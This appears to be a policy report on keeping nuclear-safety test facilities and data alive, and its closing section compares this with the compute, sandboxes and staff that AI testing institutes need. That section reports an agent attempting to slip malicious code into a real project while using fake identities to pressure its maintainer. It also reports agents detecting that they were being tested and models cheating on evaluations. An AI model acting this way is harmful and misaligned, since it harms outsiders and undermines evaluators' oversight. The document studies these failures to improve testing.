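PKL's closure began in April 2024, according to the NEA's *Towards a more integrated approach to safety research in thermal-hydraulic processes*, about five months before the ETHARINUS project was due to end. When the project's participants met that June in Erlangen, the German city where PKL stood, they were finishing ETHARINUS and discussing a proposal for SYSTHER, in which Framatome would be one of three operators. The ATHENA plan also dates the closure to 2024, but the 2025 roadmap still described PKL as about to reach its end, perhaps because that passage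 was written earlier or because closing such a rig takes time.

None of these documents gives a reason. One joint project was under way and the next was in preparation, so the lack of one is a poor explanation. Germany had shut its last nuclear power plants in April 2023, which probably weakened the case for public support there. Researchers had also largely resolved the boron-dilution problem studied at PKL for years, and the project income was losing value. Any of these could have led a company to stop, but nothing published shows which did.

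The 2021 group said that PKL was in danger of closing between 2021 and 2024, which turned out to be right, at least by the later of its two sets of dates. PKL closed even though member countries had this warning and had a project at the rig throughout that period.

Researchers can still request the results of the first three PKL projects from the NEA's data bank, but they can no longer run new tests at PKL to follow up on them. PKL reproduced four separate cooling loops, so experimenters could study accidents in which the loops behave differently from one another, such as cooling a reactor down while some of its steam generators are cut off. It was also one of the main facilities used for counterpart tests with ROSA and ATLAS. After PKL closed, the NEA counted LUT University's laboratory in Finland among the few left in Europe that could do this kind of work.

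The closure also ended a form of training. Framatome (2025) describes a course that combined classroom teaching with days at PKL, where trainees watched staff simulate accidents planned in advance. The trainees saw how real water and steam behaved, which a control-room simulator only calculates.

The ATHENA planners suggest that ROSA's main rig may help make up for the loss of PKL. In 2007 the group declined to act on PKL partly because ROSA could do the same work. By 2021 both were at short-term risk, although each had been treated as a reason to worry less about the other.

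### Did the reviews save PANDA?

The 2021 group wrote that the CSNI's response to the two earlier reviews had "kept a number of facilities active that would otherwise have been lost". This is true of a given rig only if the rig was about to close, the review led to a project there, and the project kept it open. The NEA's best example is PANDA, which the group listed in its table of threatened facilities as still operating as a result of NEA projects.

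Many other facilities on the 2001 group's list closed within a few years, which is some evidence that the danger was real. For PANDA, the reviews show that its funded programme was ending, but they cite no decision to close it, no budget that left out the rig and no plan to dismantle it. PANDA also remained open after all three reviews warned that it was at risk.

PANDA may have stayed open after those three warnings because the NEA stepped in each time, or the warnings may have been too pessimistic and its owner, the Paul Scherrer Institute, would have found a way to keep it running. The institute's two members in the 2001 group were well placed to know which, but they also had a reason to stress the risk of closure.

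The link between review and project is strongest for SETH, which the CSNI set up in direct response to the 2001 group's work. It is weaker for SETH-2, which the 2021 group counted as a result of the 2007 review but which began the same year the review came out. Countries usually need more than a year to arrange a joint project, so they had probably started planning SETH-2 earlier, though the review may have helped to justify it.

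After SETH-2 ended in 2010, researchers at PANDA carried out the two HYMERES projects, although no full review that could have prompted them appeared between 2007 and 2021. The institute had already run several such projects, knew the procedure and had partners who were used to its data. The first review may have contributed indirectly, since the habit of running these projects began with SETH. But the later projects show that countries can keep funding a rig without a new review that lists it as essential.

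Whether the projects kept PANDA open is the hardest part to establish. A host normally pays about half of a joint project, so the CSNI can help only those facilities whose hosts already want to keep them. The Swiss might have paid for a smaller national programme without partners, or they may have paid their half only because other countries' interest showed that the rig was worth having. The institute's budgets from around 2000 and 2006, along with its plans in case the projects fell through, would largely settle the question, but the reviews do not include them.

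SETH probably made it easier to keep PANDA open, and PANDA might have closed without it. The NEA's evidence does not fully support its statement that such facilities would otherwise have been lost.

### The rigs that survived without an NEA project

What happened to two American rigs adds to the doubt. In 2007 the group considered APEX at Oregon State University and PUMA at Purdue University to be at short-term risk. It recommended a joint project for PANDA but not for PUMA, which served the same type of reactor. Fourteen years later PANDA and PUMA were both running, and of the two, only PANDA was again at short-term risk.

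The 2021 NEA group wrote that APEX and PUMA had survived "presumably" because of strong industry support. If so, either the 2007 group had misjudged how much companies would pay, or companies had changed their minds. "Presumably" suggests that nobody had asked the two universities, though a call to each might have taught the group something about how threatened rigs recover.

PUMA had the short-term label and received no NEA project, but it was still working fourteen years later. The same was true of VULCANO, which had help from national and European Union projects. PUMA's survival does not show that PANDA would have survived alone, because American reactor companies may have had commercial reasons to use APEX and PUMA, and PANDA might not have found similar customers in Switzerland.

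Of the 22 rigs whose status in 2021 is known, 13 had hosted an NEA joint project or were about to, and all 13 were open. The 2021 review names no NEA project at the other nine, six of which had closed. This wider comparison seems at first to suggest that NEA projects helped keep rigs open.

But this is not a fair test, because a rig has to be open to host a project, and the longer it stays open, the more chances it has to get one. For example, the group considered QUENCH at short-term risk in 2007, but the only NEA project that the 2021 review names there was just beginning or still under discussion at the time of that review. That project cannot explain how QUENCH survived the previous fourteen years. The national programmes that the group also mentions are a more likely explanation.

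The need for host support also distorts the comparison. Owners and governments that wanted to keep a rig were more likely both to propose a project and to keep the rig open without one. SPES had no project because Italy did not support it, and a rig that its own country will not fund is at risk of closing anyway. Separating the effect of the projects from the effect of a committed host would require comparing similar rigs with equally willing hosts, where only some of the rigs got a project. PANDA and PUMA come closest to this, and both survived.

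The NEA is also assessing its own work. The CSNI asked for the reviews, acted on them, and then appointed the group that judged the results. It had already said in its 2008 OECD Nuclear Energy Agency statement that joint projects had proved effective in preserving competence and infrastructure, although PANDA, the main rig preserved, had just gone back on the list of facilities in immediate danger. Later documents also provide little outside scrutiny, because two members of the 2021 group were among the main writers of the 2025 roadmap and a third helped write the ATHENA plan.

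This doesn't make the assessments dishonest. The 2021 group listed the closures as well as the successes, and it volunteered the information about APEX and PUMA even though that weakens its case. But the people who write these documents know the rigs, the owners and one another, and an outside evaluator would probably have asked harder questions about what would have happened without the projects.

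### What regulators got from the experiments

In its summary of the 2007 review, the NEA says the whole initiative aims to maintain critical experimental infrastructure. The number of open facilities is a fair measure of that aim, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone made a reactor safer, which is the infrastructure's purpose.

The NEA's accounts of PKL describe many uses of the results but name no licence, rule or regulatory decision that depended on them. The PKL-3 tests of 2012 to 2016 have the most direct link to practice. Operators of pressurised water reactors normally use the temperature of the steam or water leaving the core to decide when to start emergency measures. The experimenters simulated long power failures and coolant leaks in which the safety systems also failed, and let the core heat up considerably before starting countermeasures. The NEA reports that they established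 how well very late action worked and examined how reliable the temperature signal was. A regulator reviewing a plant's emergency procedures would want both findings, but the NEA does not say which regulators used them or what changed as a result.

Regulators have also used such results indirectly, through the computer codes they use to check a plant owner's calculations. Analysts test these codes against one another in exercises called international standard problems, and the NEA gives three examples of this kind of work. The first used a PKL test from 1981 and the second a PACTEL test from 1994. Because both tests were run before any group had called either rig threatened, they show that such rigs are useful but not that rescuing them was. The third exercise, still under way in 2024, concerns the rupture of several steam-generator tubes, an accident the PKL-4 team had also studied.

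The best evidence that the rescued rigs produced something useful is that countries kept paying for it. Regulators and the technical bodies that advise them made up almost half of the organisations in an average joint project, and countries renewed their support for PKL five times after SETH. Officials with tight research budgets could have stopped paying several times but did not. Some may have paid partly out of habit or to maintain good relations with their partners, but it would be odd for so many of them to keep buying data for twenty years if they had no use for it.

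## When a facility can be allowed to close

Keeping a rig open uses money that could pay for experiments elsewhere, so closing one is sometimes the right decision. There are three good reasons to accept a closure: researchers have settled the safety question, another facility can do the work, or someone has saved the data and the know-how. The last is the weakest, because analysts can reuse old measurements but can't run a new test on an archive. Owners should still save the data whenever they close a rig, since analysts may need to revisit even a settled question.

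### Settling the question

The CSNI agreed on good practice and closure criteria for research in 2003, in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collective Statement Concerning Nuclear Safety Research*. Member countries set research priorities in different ways and used different criteria for ending projects. The statement's foreword treats closure as an ordinary part of running research well. It recommends that managers clearly define a project's objectives, deliverables and schedule, monitor its progress regularly, and consider closure as part of that monitoring.

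Clear objectives give specialists and managers a basis for arguing about whether more tests are needed. Without them, a specialist can always propose another interesting test, and a manager who is short of money can call the existing results good enough.

The committee also considered what regulators and industry may lose when research ends, including expertise and facilities. A team can complete every test in its programme and still have a rig that other researchers need. Before dismantling the rig, the owner should find out whether it could help answer anyone else's open questions.

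Canada came closest to this with RD-14M, a full-height model of a heavy-water reactor's cooling circuit, which researchers had used to study accidents up to and including a complete power failure. Before the owner decommissioned it in 2019, the industry and the regulator agreed that no open issue justified keeping it. The regulator's agreement is more persuasive, because companies that might have had to help pay for the rig had a reason to conclude they didn't need it.

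The 2021 NEA group nevertheless included questions about heavy-water reactors in its list of current thermal-hydraulic issues. One was how the coolant divides among the horizontal fuel channels, particularly as the channels widen with age. The group named other Canadian rigs for this work, including full-scale water loops, so answering the question may not require RD-14M. Another was natural circulation between the core and the steam generators. For this, the group named mostly rigs that model other types of reactor, and did not explain how they could be used to study heavy-water reactors.

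RD-14M's closure also left a gap in the group's list of critical facilities. The only thermal-hydraulic rig for heavy-water reactors still available on the list is the Korean moderator-cooling rig, which researchers use to study the tank of water around the fuel channels, not the main cooling circuit. India has built a rig similar in scale to RD-14M but with lower power, and the group did not know whether it was operating. The Canadian decision may well have been right, but the published reasoning is one sentence long, so an outsider can't tell which questions the industry and the regulator considered.

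A settled question can also reopen. The 2001 NEA group considered knowledge of core melting in ordinary water-cooled reactors sufficient, although it wanted more work on melt that collects at the bottom of the vessel. Twenty years later, its successor reported significant uncertainties about the later stages of melting inside the vessel. These were worst for boiling-water reactors, like the three that melted down at Fukushima, because researchers had done most of the experiments for the other main type.

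The 2001 group may have been right by the standards of its time, since regulators asked for less detail about such accidents before Fukushima. But an owner who closes a rig because its research question seems settled should at least record what the experts considered settled, for which reactors, and what would change their minds. If the rig is cheap to leave idle, as KROTOS was, the owner can also wait a few years before dismantling it.

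### Replacing the facility

ARTIST, a Swiss rig, was a scaled-down steam generator. The thin tubes in a steam generator separate the radioactive water that cools the core from the steam that drives the turbine. If some tubes break during a severe accident, radioactive particles can escape through the steam pipes and bypass the containment. Some of the particles stick to surfaces on the way, and regulators need to know how many. ARTIST included the tube bundle and the separator and dryer above it, a combination that the 2021 group called unique.

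After ARTIST closed, the group pointed to AEOLUS in South Korea as a partial replacement. Researchers there use a model of the steam generators in two Korean reactor designs to measure how many particles stay close to the break. The group thought these measurements could answer some of the more general questions about how particles are retained. It did not suggest that AEOLUS could show what happens along the rest of the path, or in a steam generator of the design that ARTIST reproduced.

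The group considered Canada's hydrogen combustion rigs unique in scale and versatility, but thought that THAI in Germany could take over some of their work, such as testing recombiners and studying how hydrogen mixes and forms layers. THAI could not take over research on the transition from burning to detonation. An ordinary flame travels more slowly than sound, and the pressure rises fairly evenly throughout the building. In some conditions the flame accelerates until it becomes a detonation, a shock wave that travels faster than sound and hits the walls much harder. A flame needs room to accelerate, so a small vessel may not show whether a detonation would occur in a large building.

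The group wrote that this research would need additional facilities if member countries required it. In that case, it suggested assessing some of the large facilities listed by HySafe, a European network on hydrogen safety. The group did not decide the main question, which is whether anyone needs the research. China has two vessels for studying hydrogen combustion, but their dimensions imply volumes of only about 13 and 31 cubic metres.

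The 2021 review doesn't make clear which Canadian rigs closed. One table names the larger one as LSCF and another as LSVCTF, but elsewhere the review describes LSCF as a usable 1,700-cubic-metre vessel for studying how gases mix. The text calls the closed rigs combustion facilities, which suggests that LSCF may still exist. Anyone using the review to find a replacement would have to ask the Canadians which rigs remain.

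A replacement facility may also be at risk of closing. The group argued that the Canadian closures made it more important to keep THAI open, but it also considered THAI to be at short-term risk. Each time a committee accepts a closure because a substitute exists, losing that substitute would do more harm. Zero-power reactors had a similar problem. PROTEUS in Switzerland, MINERVE in France and TCA in Japan had all stopped operating since 2007, and Japan's STACY, a candidate to replace some of the lost capacity, was also in shutdown when the group wrote.

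### Replacements that do not exist yet

Relying on an unfinished facility is riskier still. The 2021 group expected three new reactors to fill some of the gaps left by the loss of Halden, NRU and JMTR.

| Reactor | Start date given in 2021 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Jules Horowitz Reactor, France | 2022 in one table, mid-2020s in the conclusions | By 2023 the French atomic energy commission was planning for 2032–2034 |
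| Versatile Test Reactor, United States | Could be complete by 2026 | Congress provided no money for it in the 2022 budget |
| MYRRHA, Belgium | Mid-2030s | Not yet due; the Belgians are first building the particle accelerator that will drive it |

Under the newer French schedule, the Jules Horowitz Reactor will start at least 14 years after Halden and NRU closed. The American date had become impossible to meet well before 2026, and it is too early to tell whether the Belgian one will be met.

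Refurbishment has been more dependable. France finished rebuilding CABRI in 2017 and the United States refurbished TREAT in 2018, so both were already available when the group wrote. But they are mainly useful for short pulses of power and can't replace the long, steady irradiation that researchers carried out at Halden.

Power plants can do a little of this work. The operator of Vogtle 2, in the US state of Georgia, has loaded complete fuel assemblies with chromium-coated cladding, which is meant to withstand accidents better. This shows how the fuel performs in normal service, but researchers still need a test reactor to find out whether the coating works in an accident.

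A committee should count a facility as a replacement only if it is running, has funding for the next few years, and is open to the same users. A reactor under construction may eventually fill the gap, but until it does, users have to do without the tests or find another way to run them.

### How many facilities are enough?

The 2001 NEA group did not settle how much duplication among test facilities reactor safety needs. It asked for a study of whether one major thermal-hydraulic rig worldwide for each reactor type would be enough, but in its thermal-hydraulics chapter it recommended keeping most of the existing rigs and maintaining experimental capabilities "almost at the present level".

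The group wanted centres of competence in several places. It also had technical reasons to want more than one rig per reactor type, since each large rig was unique in some way and none could validate a code alone. If these reasons are correct, the study could hardly have found that one was enough.

All the group's members accepted both recommendations. They may have meant that countries should keep the rigs for now but plan for when they could no longer afford to. Among their successors, the 2007 group accepted one rig per type, while the ATHENA planners asked for more.

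The main argument for fewer rigs is that they reduce fixed costs. Replacing two half-used rigs with one busy rig halves the number of buildings, maintenance budgets and teams needed, and gives the remaining team more practice. Concentrating the money on one rig could also pay for better instruments.

One reason to duplicate rigs is the risk of closure. Of the 22 listed rigs whose status in 2021 is known, six had closed, or about 27%. If each reactor type had a single rig with that chance of closing, about a quarter of the types would lose their only rig. With two rigs per type and independent closures, about 7% would lose both. The real benefit is smaller, because tight budgets and falling interest in a reactor type can close both rigs together. A single well-funded rig might also be less likely to close than either of two poorly funded ones.

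Duplication also lets researchers check one another's results. They made many comparisons between MINERVE and another reactor, DIMPLE, when both were available. The 2001 group warned that closing more reactor physics facilities would leave countries short of expertise and independent measurements, and by 2021 three more had stopped operating.

One rig per type is therefore a reasonable minimum when a reactor type is in decline and the main questions about it are settled. It is a poor target for a type that many countries plan to build, because one country could then end experiments that all of them need by closing its rig.

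### Can simulation replace experiments?

Better computer models are another possible reason to let rigs close. The codes that simulate whole reactor systems have matured over the past two decades, and analysts can now calculate the flow of water or gas in much more detail. A calculation also costs far less than an experiment on a large rig, and analysts can repeat it with hundreds of small changes.

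Some questions can be studied without a dedicated facility. The 2021 NEA group listed no facility for studying how high pressure inside the reactor vessel affects a core-melt accident, because it considered this mainly a matter for analysis. It also thought that research on accident management, the measures operators take to stop or limit a severe accident, didn't need its own facility, because analysts could use data from experiments on other issues.

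The group was more doubtful about using detailed flow simulations to calculate how much pressure is lost where a pipe bends or changes width. Analysts could get values this way, but with errors large enough to matter, and they would then be using those values in another uncertain calculation. The work also becomes cumbersome when steam and water flow together.

A stronger objection comes from new reactor designs, many of which depend on passive safety systems. The forces driving these systems are weak compared with a pump, so small details can change the result. The group's examples included leaks, slight errors in installing horizontal pipes, heat losses and small amounts of gas that will not condense. A code can agree well with tests of pump-driven systems without calculating these effects correctly. In some small reactors, the core, cooling system and containment also affect one another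 more directly, so it is harder to rely on tests of each part alone.

Newer methods of analysis also need better measurements. Analysts used to allow for what they didn't know by making pessimistic assumptions. Now they increasingly calculate the most likely outcome and its uncertainty, which they can do properly only if they know how accurate the test data are. ATHENA's planners expect machine learning to add to this need, because engineers will need well-organised experimental data to train and check the models.

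Simulation can reduce the number of tests by helping analysts choose the most informative experiment and avoid repeating ones whose outcome they can predict. The need for new data does not justify keeping every old rig. A rig with few instruments, built to study a system that new reactors no longer use, is a better candidate for closure than one that researchers can adapt. Owners and funders have to judge each rig separately.

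### Saving the data

When a facility closes, researchers can lose the measurements, the documents that explain them, and the skills of the people who made them. The measurements are of little use without the documents, because an analyst simulating a test needs to know the length of every pipe, the position of each sensor, when each valve opened, and how much heat escaped through the insulation.

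In 2001 the NEA group warned that the database for validating present and future codes was "eroding", and that nobody could recover lost data from large experiments. It recommended an international project, centred on the NEA Data Bank, to preserve the essential data. For severe-accident facilities about to close, it asked for a complete database of at least the best-qualified experiments. It also wanted the experimenters to document the technical solutions they had found for operating and instrumenting their rigs. A future team could need those solutions to build a replacement.

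Reactor physicists have made the most visible progress. An NEA science committee called for international databases of experiments on reactor physics, radiation shielding and the fuel cycle, according to *International database to collate all nuclear research information*, a notice from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. The six experts who wrote the proposal wanted a standard computer-readable format and a record of how the experimenters made their measurements. The NEA now maintains shared collections on subjects including shielding, reactor cores, fuel behaviour and the composition of spent fuel.

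Thermal-hydraulics was in a worse state. Twenty years after the first warning, the 2021 NEA group reported that data from the large programmes of the 1970s to 1990s had become difficult to obtain or of questionable availability. Prompted by Halden's closure, it made four recommendations:

- Each NEA joint safety research project should have a plan for preserving its data and send a copy of the primary data to the agency.
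- The CSNI's working groups should identify the key datasets in their fields.
- A task group drawn from several NEA committees should consider how to store data, how to choose what to keep, and what information must accompany the measurements.
- The working groups should then choose a way to preserve each key dataset and set up an activity to do it.

The requirement to send a copy is the most practical of these, because it applies while the experimenters are still at work and can answer questions. But it covers only joint projects. The 2021 review names no NEA project at RD-14M, ARTIST or the Canadian hydrogen rigs, so the requirement would not have protected their results even if it had been in force. Saving those results would depend on the owners, or on a working group deciding the data were important enough. The group also set no deadlines and did not say who would pay.

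The CSNI has since created a Senior Expert Group on Preservation of Key Data Sets, which the NEA names in the July 2026 plan for ATHENA. It is unclear how many datasets the group has selected or secured. The work is evidently unfinished, because the planners still list data preservation among ATHENA's tasks and intend to look for opportunities to set up central data repositories.

Skills are harder to save than data. An experienced operator knows which sensor tends to drift, how long the rig takes to settle before a test, and whether an odd reading is a fault or a discovery. Some of this can go into a manual, but people learn most of it by running experiments with someone who has done it before. Argonne National Laboratory had a good way to preserve such knowledge when it moved from its MCCI rig to a new one, because the new project could reuse some of the old expertise and components. The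 ATHENA planners want young researchers to work directly with established experimentalists. Both approaches require another rig to be running before the old team retires.

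## Compute, secure test environments and expert staff for AI testing

Government AI testing institutes evaluate advanced AI models, often before the developers release them. One of the largest is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023. Its staff test whether models can help someone attack a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon, and how easily users can get around a model's safeguards. They also test agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The staff report problems to the developer, who tries to fix them. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

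The British government founded the institute for a reason similar to the case for confirmatory research in reactor safety. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which uses the body's original name, ministers argued that governments needed to understand AI better to make effective policy on it. They wanted a public body to build up its own evidence.

Testing AI models requires compute, secure test environments and expert staff. Compute is processing time on specialised chips, whether an institute owns the chips, rents them or pays a developer each time it uses a model. A secure test environment is an isolated computer system that keeps the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model), the test questions and the model's actions contained. Expert staff design the tests, run them and judge the results. In the 2001 NEA group's terms, a cluster of chips is a facility,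 and an institute has the capability to test a model only if it also has people who know how to use that facility.

### Access to unreleased models

A publicly funded institute can have all of these resources and still have no new model to test, because developers decide who may use a model before its release.

Institutes need the same cooperation from developers for some tests of released models. Developers usually add filters that block dangerous requests, and evaluators who want to know what a model could do without the filters have to ask the developer to switch them off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that AISI can test some models without filters because developers treat it as a trusted testing partner.

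The arrangement is voluntary, as AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* makes clear for Anthropic and OpenAI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and would need new legislation to get it.

In September 2026, the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had now declined twice within a month to submit a model for testing. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House reversed its decision in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the interruption lasted 17 days and conclude that AISI can no longer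 take its privileged access for granted.

Other countries can't count on using the Russian facilities on the NEA's monitoring list. Access to an AI model is also uncertain, and it can change much faster because a developer can grant or withdraw it within days.

Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download their weights. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. AISI reported that the model's cyber capabilities trailed those of the leading closed American models. AISI had previously found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute without early access could therefore still study most of the dangerous abilities, but only some months after the leading developers had created them.

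### What a test consumes

When evaluators test a closed model, they usually send it tasks over the internet, and the model runs on the developer's chips. The evaluators pay by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes.

An agent can use many tokens on a hard task because it tries one approach after another and rereads its earlier work. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, according to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). That budget is equivalent to roughly 75 million English words. The model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit.

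The cost depends on the price of tokens, which varies between models. At an assumed average of US$10 per million, an attempt that used the whole token budget would cost US$1,000. Ten attempts on each of two simulated networks would cost US$20,000 for one model, or US$140,000 for seven. The US$140,000 is roughly a tenth of what the SYSTHER project spends in a year on tests at five thermal-hydraulic facilities. But it pays for only one kind of test, and evaluators have to repeat the work whenever an important new model appears.

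Setting a lower limit saves money but affects the result. AISI found that raising the limit changed how capable a model appeared, how difficult a task it could solve, and even how fast the leading models seemed to be improving. In July 2026 the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A government that relies on cheap tests may underestimate what a model could do for an attacker willing to run it for longer.

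Evaluators also have to repeat each test, since the same model can behave differently every time. In July 2026, for example, AISI staff ran the same type of cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour |
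|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 104 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Unknown |

The last column follows from the formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives the chance of missing something in *n* runs if a model does it in a share *p* of its runs. With ten runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, evaluators would have had about a 75% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

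These numbers are rough, because one case in 35 runs is a poor guide to the true rate and the formula assumes independent runs. The runs in AISI's tests were not fully independent, since one agent left instructions online that later agents found and used. Still, the calculation shows why a small test can be enough to show that a model often misbehaves, but not that it never does.

Better statistics can save some compute. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

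Institutes need chips they control to test open-weight models, especially when the test involves altering the model. In October 2026, AISI reported on whether open-weight AI models of proteins are safer when hazardous data is left out of their training. The filtering worked, but its effect might not survive further training. To find this kind of weakness, researchers have to train the model further themselves, which they cannot do through a service that only answers questions.

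Several governments pay for chips that outside researchers can use. In the United States, the National Science Foundation supports the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource and is setting up an operations centre for it, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run jointly (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The centre should give more researchers the computing power and other resources they need to develop AI (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). Britain has the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, Japan has ABCI, and European countries share machines through the EuroHPC programme.

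These machines serve many kinds of research, so the number of public chips in a country is a poor guide to how many its testing institute can use. If a developer offers a model shortly before release, evaluators need the chips that week and can't wait for the next round of applications. A shared academic machine may also be unsuitable for a model that its developer wants to keep secret, or for one that might attack other computers.

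### Isolating a model from the outside world

Developers worry about losing a model's weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Evaluators worry about leaking their test questions, because some contain hazardous details and a developer who has seen the questions could train a model to pass the test without making it safer. Both also have to protect outsiders from an agent that can send messages, run programs and break into computers.

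Evaluators use isolated networks mainly to protect outsiders and their own systems. At AISI, agents work inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on real ones. An agent can have full control of its virtual machine and still be unable to reach the institute's other systems. Engineers can block all outside connections or let the agent reach only a few approved addresses, for example to download a tool.

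A closed test environment can still leak information about who is running it. In April 2026, AISI's engineers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in such an environment and tried to hide where it was. AISI reported that the agent still identified the institute, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. A model with this information may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The institute's researchers have also built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests that measures whether agents can break out of closed environments.

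#### The UK incident

In July 2026, agents at AISI reached real people without escaping their test environment, because the institute had given them internet access so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code.

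AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being careful. Its staff discovered the problem when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system, and they stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had by then gone on for three days, since 25 July, because no one had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked.

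The institute had accepted the risk of giving earlier, less capable models open internet access, and concluded that it should have reconsidered sooner. In its October account of the incident, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

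Anthropic has also found four incidents that began with a mistake. In cyber tests built by one of its evaluation partners, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. AISI, by contrast, had opened the connection on purpose. In both cases, preventing harm would not have depended on the model's own judgement if there had been a barrier outside its control that someone had checked before the test began.

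AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and was ready to resume most testing about two months later. By then, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reassessed how it designs them. Several of its teams worked on these changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. For most of those two months, the institute still had its chips, staff and access to new models, but it lacked an environment in which it was willing to run its most dangerous cyber tests.

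#### Realistic tests without real targets

Evaluators can study some dangerous behaviour in a sealed copy of the original setting. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this for the July incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were also simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other developers.

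Such behaviour is harder to interpret in a simulation, because a model that thinks its victims are imaginary may not intend to hurt anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat it as important evidence of a failure. Their recommendation seems right, because the July incident showed that a model can believe its targets are imaginary when they are real.

Realism is also a problem for cyber ranges, the simulated networks that agents try to break into. According to the summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the ranges in that test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model's success did not show that it could break into a well-defended network. AISI also expected that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models. Owners have kept thermal-hydraulic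 rigs useful for decades by adding new instruments and parts, but a cyber range may need major changes every time a much better model comes out.

### Secure enclaves

Hardware can help a developer and an evaluator keep secrets from each other. Without it, either the developer has to risk handing over the model weights, or the evaluator has to risk sending the test questions to the developer's computers.

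A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where a program can work on data that the computer's owner cannot read. The data stay encrypted until they are inside it. Before the developer and the evaluator share any secrets, the chip produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, and each of them checks that record against the program they agreed on. If it matches, they release the keys to the model weights and the test questions. The program then runs the test and returns only the results that both have approved.

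OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has led pilots of this approach. In 2024, staff from Anthropic and AISI tried it on a small scale with NVIDIA H100 chips. Anthropic supplied an open-source model instead of one of its own, and AISI supplied questions from a biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the questions were also public. The pilot could therefore test whether the procedure worked, but neither organisation used it to protect anything valuable.

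In a later pilot that used real confidential material, Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for testing by AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used unpublished questions from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, while the Singapore institute used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the responses.

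This is a substantial advance, but difficulties remain. Flash-Lite was designed to be small and cheap, and a larger model would need many more protected chips working together. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware to keep their questions hidden from Google. The pilot tested answers to questions, whereas an agent in a cyber test needs tools and often a network, and an enclave does not limit what the agent can do through an open connection. A test of a secret model with dangerous cyber skills would need both an enclave and an isolated network.

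OpenMined also depends on grants and donations, including a multi-year commitment from the funder Coefficient Giving. If a grant ends, the team could break up even if the software remains available, as can happen to the team at a test rig between joint projects.

### The people who run the tests

AISI has grown quickly. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) lists more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and AISI now says it has more than 100 technical staff. The Star reported a total of roughly 100 employees in May 2026, although AISI also employs policy, operations and strategy staff. AISI and The Star probably used different dates or definitions.

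A hundred people is not many for this range of work. In July 2026, AISI published findings on Kimi K3, on the monitors that AI companies use internally, on how compute budgets change test results and on models that cheat. It had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators can't rely on a score alone. A specialist who understands the task has to check how the model got its answer. Software can search the records for suspicious passages, but the specialist has to decide what they mean.

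Governments compete for these specialists with the companies whose models they test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI pays less than the private sector but has still been effective at recruiting leading technical people into government. One computer scientist told a reporter that he had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. But an institute that relies on people valuing the work enough to accept lower pay is vulnerable if the work becomes less attractive, for instance because the institute loses early access to new models.

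Many of AISI's leaders have also worked for developers or intelligence agencies. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Some members of the NEA's expert groups had similar ties to the owners of the facilities they reviewed.

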